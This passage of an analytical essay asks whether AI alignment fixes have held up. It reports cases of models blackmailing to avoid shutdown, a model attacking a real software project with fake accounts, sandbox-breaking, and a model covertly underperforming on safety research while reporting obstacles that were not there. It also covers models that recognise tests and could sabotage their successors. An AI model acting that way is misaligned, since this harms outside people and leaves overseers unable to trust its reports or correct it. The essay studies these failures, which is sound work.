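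Others expect no second chance. Soares describes a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new kinds of problem but its alignment does not. The argument is that an agent can discover a mistaken belief when acting on it fails, but it can pursue the wrong goal very successfully. Methods that worked on every earlier model could then break just when failure can't be undone. Soares says he is pessimistic because he thinks almost nobody is working on the central parts of the problem, not because of its sheer technical difficulty.

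| Position | Do results from present models carry over to superhuman ones? | Will errors stay correctable? |
|---|---|---|
| Garriga-Alonso | Mostly | Yes, each model helps to check the next |
| Leike | Not directly | Probably, if a trusted automated researcher comes first |
| Barak | Yes, as long as models don't start to scheme | For now, but each error will cost more |
| Hubinger | Only weakly | Perhaps not, once people can't check the work |
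| Soares | No | No |

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment makes no further progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. The two estimates cover different events, but even the lowest figure is far above the risk anyone would accept from a nuclear reactor. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reach that standard.

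### What can present models show about superhuman ones?

The optimists' evidence comes from models that people can still check. Garriga-Alonso answers that a model on its way to dangerous ability should first pass through a stage when it has bad intentions and hides them badly, and that nobody has seen this on a serious scale. This argument is reasonable as long as a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported that the company could rely on that reasoning less and less, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any down.

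Pachocki also identified a weakness in the idea that human writing makes models good. A model may start with well-meaning thoughts, but if training pushes it hard enough towards difficult goals, it can learn to bend those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goals. The other common method, rewarding behaviour that fits a written set of principles, works well on average but depends on the model applying those principles in situations its training never covered. He calls this kind of generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment and says no satisfactory theory of it exists.

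Some researchers don't accept that present models are well aligned. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that models try to look successful at a task. It attributes this to a jumble of habits that training rewarded, not to a coherent plan, but considers it a sign of problems that would be catastrophic if left unsolved.

Researchers even disagree about whether people can still check the models' work. At the turn of the year, Hubinger and Leike thought people could. Two months after Leike, Barak wrote that AI had arguably outgrown reliable human supervision, and that alignment had kept improving because models could monitor one another. He seems to have had a lower bar in mind, since he compared models with the people companies typically hire to rate their answers, while Leike was thinking of expert researchers. Monitoring by other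 models also works only if they don't collude. A second model can catch the first one cutting corners, but not if both want to deceive their developers.

Superhuman work can sometimes be checked, as in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to produce in November was 17.4 million lines long before Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to 76,000. No person could read the longer version, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alignment research has no equivalent of Lean, because nobody has written down exactly what a computer should check.

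A partial test is possible before superhuman models arrive. In "sandwiching" experiments, people who know little about a subject use AI to supervise a more capable model, and experts then judge how well they did. The test is partial because someone always knows the right answer. Garriga-Alonso considers the results so far strong evidence for his view, but he conceded in an exchange with Hubinger that a proper test may have to wait for superhuman models.

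### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

After GPT-4's release in 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained that many people on LessWrong, a forum for such debates, would not acknowledge it if a substantial part of the alignment problem were solved. He cited a 2019 blog post in which Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov warned that a household robot told to clean a room might break a vase because its designers had forgotten to specify that vases should stay whole. Barnett asked readers to imagine a robot that cleaned well, broke nothing, respected ordinary morals and let people switch it off. He predicted that many pessimists would say this had never been the hard part. He argued that GPT-4 already acted on what people meant most of the time, so they should change their minds to some degree.

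Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, replied that he had written for years that AI would be good at predicting what people approve of long before it was dangerous. He had said he worried about systems too clever for people to understand and systems that deceive. He admitted that he had expected reinforcement learning over long tasks to matter more by then, and agreed that some prominent pessimists had not acknowledged how far events differed from their expectations. Shah conceded that he had clearly been wrong early on to see the problem as one of writing down the right goal.

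Someone on MIRI's side replied by citing a paper from its first research agenda. The paper warned about machines that understand their designers' intentions without acting on them. Barnett answered that GPT-4 did act on its designers' intentions. Another participant said the old warnings were about agents with long-term aims, which language models barely had. Barnett thought this made the warnings true but unimportant, because people could use obedient assistants that weren't such agents to help with the rest of the work.

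Barnett was right that researchers had published a criterion and that models were coming close to meeting it. Someone who had treated the vase problem as central should say, as Shah did, that it now looks easier than expected. But the 2019 post explicitly set aside how AI behaves in unfamiliar conditions, and Barnett agreed that this still looked hard. The charge is also weaker against today's more cautious researchers. OpenAI's 2023 announcement already defined the problem as supervising systems much smarter than people, and Hubinger and Leike still use that criterion.

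### Will errors stay correctable?

Transformer quotes Garriga-Alonso as saying that alignment is easier than people feared mainly because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". New models are expensive to train and improve on earlier ones only gradually, so no single model should gain a decisive advantage. When one misbehaves, its developers can learn from the failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls.

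Hubinger agreed in their exchange that one new model was unlikely to be able to take over the world, but he worried about a slower failure. Developers will use each model to help design the next, so a misaligned model could quietly sabotage safety research, pass its own aims on to its successor, and leave seizing power to a later, more capable model. Garriga-Alonso replied that developers would have plenty of time to examine such a model with the help of the one before it.

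The risk of releasing a seriously flawed model depends heavily on whether developers would notice the flaw. Suppose they release ten generations of models, each with a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If they catch 95 per cent of flaws in time, the chance that at least one gets past them is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. If they catch only half, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Optimists and pessimists could therefore agree about how often flaws arise and still disagree this much about the outcome, because they expect developers to catch different shares of them.

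Hubinger also argued that supervision will keep getting harder because capabilities grow exponentially, putting each model further ahead of the last. Another researcher objected that this depends on how capabilities are measured. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, but their scores in head-to-head comparisons have risen at a roughly steady rate. Neither measure shows how well one model can supervise the next, so researchers would have to test that directly.

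### The autumn of 2026

By September 2026, senior researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic were saying publicly that their companies had not solved alignment. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He still called OpenAI's newest model significantly better aligned than the one before. He was judging whether alignment was good enough for a particular decision, how fast to build more capable AI, and he favored slowing down when necessary. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

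On 9 September, a day after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In 2025 he had called Leike's plan to build an automated alignment researcher very good, but warned that the automated researcher would itself have to be aligned and might not have enough time. Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, quotes his further worry that AI was improving itself faster than Anthropic had expected.

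Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, raised a different objection on 22 November. He found it hard to imagine people controlling AI a thousand times smarter than they are, and he rejected any "handover" of society to it (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Carlsmith doesn't count a voluntary transfer of power as a loss of control, because the AI has taken only what people meant to give it. If people chose to let well-behaved AI systems run their companies, courts and armies, alignment could still count as solved by Carlsmith's definition, but Wang would regard the result as a failure.

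## Have announced fixes to AI safety problems held up?

Nobody can yet check a claim to have aligned superhuman AI, but developers and researchers also announce narrower fixes, some of which are old enough to follow up. The cases below are too few and too far from a random sample to give a failure rate, but they are unusually well documented, so readers can compare the original claims with later test results.

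### Defences for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that labels what is in a picture. In 2013 researchers discovered that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong label with high confidence. Within a few years, dozens of papers offered defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, published in February 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted for that spring. They defeated six completely and one partly before the conference met.

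The inventors had stated how large a change each defence should withstand, and the new attacks stayed within those limits. By the inventors' own criteria, six of the claims were false when they were made, and a seventh was partly false. The defences had withstood the attacks their inventors knew and tested. But an attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack doesn't suit it, and the score is the same in both cases. One of the two surviving defences came with a much more modest claim. Its inventors had trained a classifier on altered pictures and reported that, under attack, it still correctly labelled slightly under half of a standard set of colour photographs.

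Later reviews of newer defences found much the same, with most of those they re-tested doing far worse than their inventors had reported.

### ChatGPT and users in distress

In 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious after reports that some users in a mental health crisis had harmed themselves or others after talking to it. On 14 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would loosen these restrictions. He wrote that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025).

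Altman reported that the problems had become less severe and predicted that fewer restrictions would be safe, but he gave no criterion for either claim. Some journalists made the claim stronger. Keegan's headline was *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's serious mental health issues*, though his article also quoted the word "mitigated". Altman spoke six weeks into a 120-day plan for this work, which OpenAI had set out in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). OpenAI had said then that the work would continue well beyond the 120 days.

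OpenAI published the data on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI counted a response as undesired if the response didn't fully comply with guidelines the company had written and checked with outside experts.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Compliant responses in automated tests | Fall in undesired responses, as judged by clinicians |
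|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% before, 92% after | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% before, 91% after | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 50% before, 97% after | 42% |

All three measures improved for every kind of conversation. The clinicians found smaller gains than the automated tests, where undesired responses about psychosis and mania fell from 73 to 8 per cent. This may be partly because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two measures used the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI chose hard conversations for its tests, so the failure rates of 8 or 9 per cent don't apply to ordinary use.

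OpenAI measured the quality of ChatGPT's responses, which is a proxy for what happens to the people who read them. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week, and even rare bad responses could reach many of them. OpenAI acknowledged that there was more to do, and in May 2026 it was still describing one part of the problem, recognising a risk that becomes clear only over time, as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

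Lawsuits are poor evidence about the fix unless the alleged harms are sorted by date. When Altman made his claim, the parents of a teenager who had taken his own life earlier that year were already suing OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Seven more suits followed in November 2025, and the four deaths they concerned had happened between June and August. All of these harms came before the October update, so they show how serious the problem was but not whether the fix worked. A suit filed in January 2026 is more relevant because it concerns a man in Colorado who died within three weeks of Altman's statement. It is still an allegation, however, and according to the complaint he was using GPT-4o rather than the updated default model.

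On 14 October 2026, a year after Altman's post, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the attorneys general accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built industry-leading protections for different ages. The filing date doesn't show when the harms happened, so the suits alone don't show that the fix failed.

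Altman's claim holds up if "mitigate" meant that bad responses had become less common. His forecast that relaxing the restrictions would be safe can't be judged, because he didn't say how much harm would count against it.

### Claude stops blackmailing

In 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which its AI model Claude worked as an agent for a fictional company. Claude learned that the company planned to shut it down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs. A year later, in *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a perfect score on this test. In *Anthropic finds answer*, heise wrote that "the problem is now considered solved".

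Anthropic had claimed less, writing that fully aligning highly intelligent models was still an unsolved problem and that its audits could not rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), a longer account of the same work, stresses that a score of zero on these tests does not guarantee safety in other situations.

Their experiments give some reason to think the improvement was not limited to the test. The researchers first trained an older model on thousands of scenarios similar to the test, using only examples of good behaviour. Its rate of misbehaviour, averaged over blackmail and two other tests, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and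 the model only gave advice. This matched that result with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader audit.

Only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were trained on scenarios like the test. Kutasov and colleagues think such training probably suppresses the tested behavior without fixing its cause. Sonnet 4.5's results fit that view. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, a later model that was not trained on such scenarios.

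The perfect scores also have weaknesses as evidence. *Teaching Claude why* says in a footnote that newer models may have read about the test during their initial training. The run of perfect scores that Anthropic announced in 2026 began with Haiku 4.5, which often wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic had therefore left the model's full results out of the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with it. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company wrote that it did not trust the tests to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

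Other failures remained. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulations for new kinds of misconduct and found four, including secret sabotage of research and help with fraud. In the sabotage scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so once. The other ten models, including five versions of Claude, never did so in 200 runs. All five Claude models sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they told the researchers what they had done. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the models, because they had searched for scenarios that led particular models to misbehave.

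### Mythos 5 in a British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models hacking exercises on a simulated network. One was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attack failed, and AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that it caused no real-world harm.

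The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models were off. The testers had also set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. But the test also showed that the testers had wrongly treated a safety problem as solved. They had given no explicit instruction against deceiving outsiders because, as AISI told Cyber Daily, it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed one.

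The incident doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about blackmail, because no blackmail took place and Anthropic had published its list of models with perfect scores before Mythos 5 came out. But it is evidence against concluding from those scores that Claude models no longer do serious harm in pursuit of a goal.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, studied the attack by resuming it from just before the model submitted the code, with simulated responses in place of the internet. They added as many as 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they asked the model directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

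They suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, a developer who tests a fix mainly by asking the model questions will think it works better than it does. Mythos 5 also tended to justify its attack with bad arguments that the maintainer was fictional. It treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers also use such tools. All the clearly invalid arguments favoured continuing.

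To test whether other models would do the same, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
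| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Mythos 5 was also unusual in Anthropic's own replays of the July incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it began the attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

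OpenAI's models show that a good result for one version may not predict the next version's behaviour well. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced the results of a new test of whether models exceed their authority when given a hard or impossible task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. But in AISI's exercises, Astra attacked outsiders about four times as often as Sol. OpenAI's figures were presumably right for its own test but a poor guide to the results of a different test of nearly the same fault.

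Astra was better in other ways. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal tasks, it produced roughly half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. When AISI told Astra that anything not listed was out of bounds, it attacked much less often.

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported a new kind of failure. Its researchers had noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it would abandon working solutions, add unnecessary steps and report obstacles that did not exist. To test this, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* on the Chinese news site IT之家, they took the same code and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version appeared to be safety research and the other ordinary work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist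 for capability tasks and 10 per cent for safety tasks, while Sol showed essentially no gap.

The gap was still 5 percentage points with openly refused tasks left out, so refusals don't explain it. It fell to 0.75 points only when the researchers also left out every run in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety work. The simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious about research that can look dangerous, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that telling the model to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger. But a model that is worried about a task can refuse it openly. By hiding its reluctance, Astra could lead researchers to conclude that a promising method doesn't work.

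Earlier tests had not revealed behaviour like Astra's. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reported no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four earlier models, although some often refused to help. Nobody had claimed that later models would do as well, so Astra's behaviour doesn't make those results a premature claim of success. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points while OpenAI was training Astra with reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not settled on a cause. A developer can introduce a fault while improving something else, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this one.

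### A large improvement, and suspicion of being tested

Anthropic's newer models show much less of the fault that Mythos 5 showed in July. In November 2026 the company tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). AISI's exercises showed an even larger fall, from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

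Mythos 5.2 looks better when compared with Mythos 5 than with Anthropic's other models. Opus 4.8, an earlier model, attacked in only 8 per cent of AISI's exercises, and in September Anthropic called Mythos 5 an outlier on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. The company also found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time. On the sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 did little better than Opus 5.5, which had already reached 3.3 per cent. Still, Anthropic identified a fault, changed its training and measured a twelvefold drop within months, much faster than armies usually correct their mistakes.

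The main reason to doubt this evidence is that the newer models often suspect they are being tested. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. Mythos 5 had done so in only 2 per cent of cases in AISI's hacking exercises.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 per cent of runs when it thinks the situation is real, and in 1 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 2 per cent of runs, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 39 per cent (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 40). If the next version suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs, they will measure about 2.6 per cent (0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 40). The measured rate would fall by more than nine-tenths, even though the new version would misbehave just as often as the old one whenever it thought the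 situation was real.

These numbers are invented, and the real figures of 96 and 3.1 per cent come from different tests. The example shows only that suspicion of being tested could produce a drop this large without any improvement in alignment. Some evidence suggests that suspicion does affect behaviour. In one version of its 2025 blackmail study, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed in 55 per cent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it concluded that it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement in Anthropic's later models comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

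Testers could limit their analysis to runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. But with suspicion voiced in 96 per cent of runs, a set of 100 would leave only four. Four runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 50 per cent, just as four safe flights couldn't rule it out for the Space Shuttle. A model can also suspect a test without writing that down, as Transformer points out about Astra, which writes less of its reasoning than earlier models. According to Financial Express, Astra could also alter its written reasoning on instruction in 61 per cent of OpenAI's trials, compared with 16 per cent for Sol.

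Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks a hacking target is fictional may attack it, seeing no victim. In 89 per cent of AISI's runs, Astra wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The attacks still broke its instructions, though, and in July Mythos 5 called a real target fictional. AISI therefore advises testers to take misconduct seriously even when the model has written that the situation is a simulation. A clean result deserves less weight when the model suspects an alignment test, since that suspicion may itself prompt good behaviour.

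### Which causes of false victory carry over from war?

The most obvious cause of premature declarations in both war and AI safety is the use of a proxy. The blackmail score and the capture of a capital were both real results, but people took them as signs of something broader. Altman's statement also resembles a government's announcement of victory before a troop withdrawal, because it justified a decision the company had its own reasons to want. Axios noted that looser rules could help OpenAI sell subscriptions. A new model's launch also creates pressure on timing, much as an election does.

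Planners in war also go wrong by assuming the enemy won't adapt. People who tried to fool image classifiers could adapt, because they could study a published defence and then change their methods. An AI model changes because its developers keep changing it. It usually isn't an opponent, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra was acting as one. A fix can therefore stop working without anyone trying to defeat it, and developers choose when to make the changes that might cause this.

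A model's reaction to being tested is roughly comparable to the inflated body counts of the Vietnam War. The American command could have sent someone else to count the dead, but a more independent tester doesn't solve the problem when a model recognises a test, because the reaction comes from the model being measured.

Developers also have advantages that no general has. They can keep an exact copy of a model and rerun the same situation with one fact changed, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with 16 facts about the maintainer. Historians can't replay December 1900 to see whether the Boers would have stopped fighting if Britain had kept its generals in South Africa. Most failures in a simulation hurt nobody, if the simulation really is closed off. Developers can also hold a model back, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in its own tests that the model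 was less reliable in describing what it had done and more likely to exceed its permissions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The version it did release, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The ability to retest and retrain brings back the problem of repeated looks. Suppose a developer retrains a model each time it fails a safety test, that the retraining never removes the fault, and that a faulty model still has a 10 per cent chance of passing. After ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one faulty version has passed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Retraining on examples that resemble the test makes passing more likely still, whether or not the fault has gone. Kutasov and colleagues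 kept the blackmail test separate from the training of later models partly for this reason. Such a test stays useful only while developers don't use its scores to choose between versions, and while the models can't read about it or recognise it.
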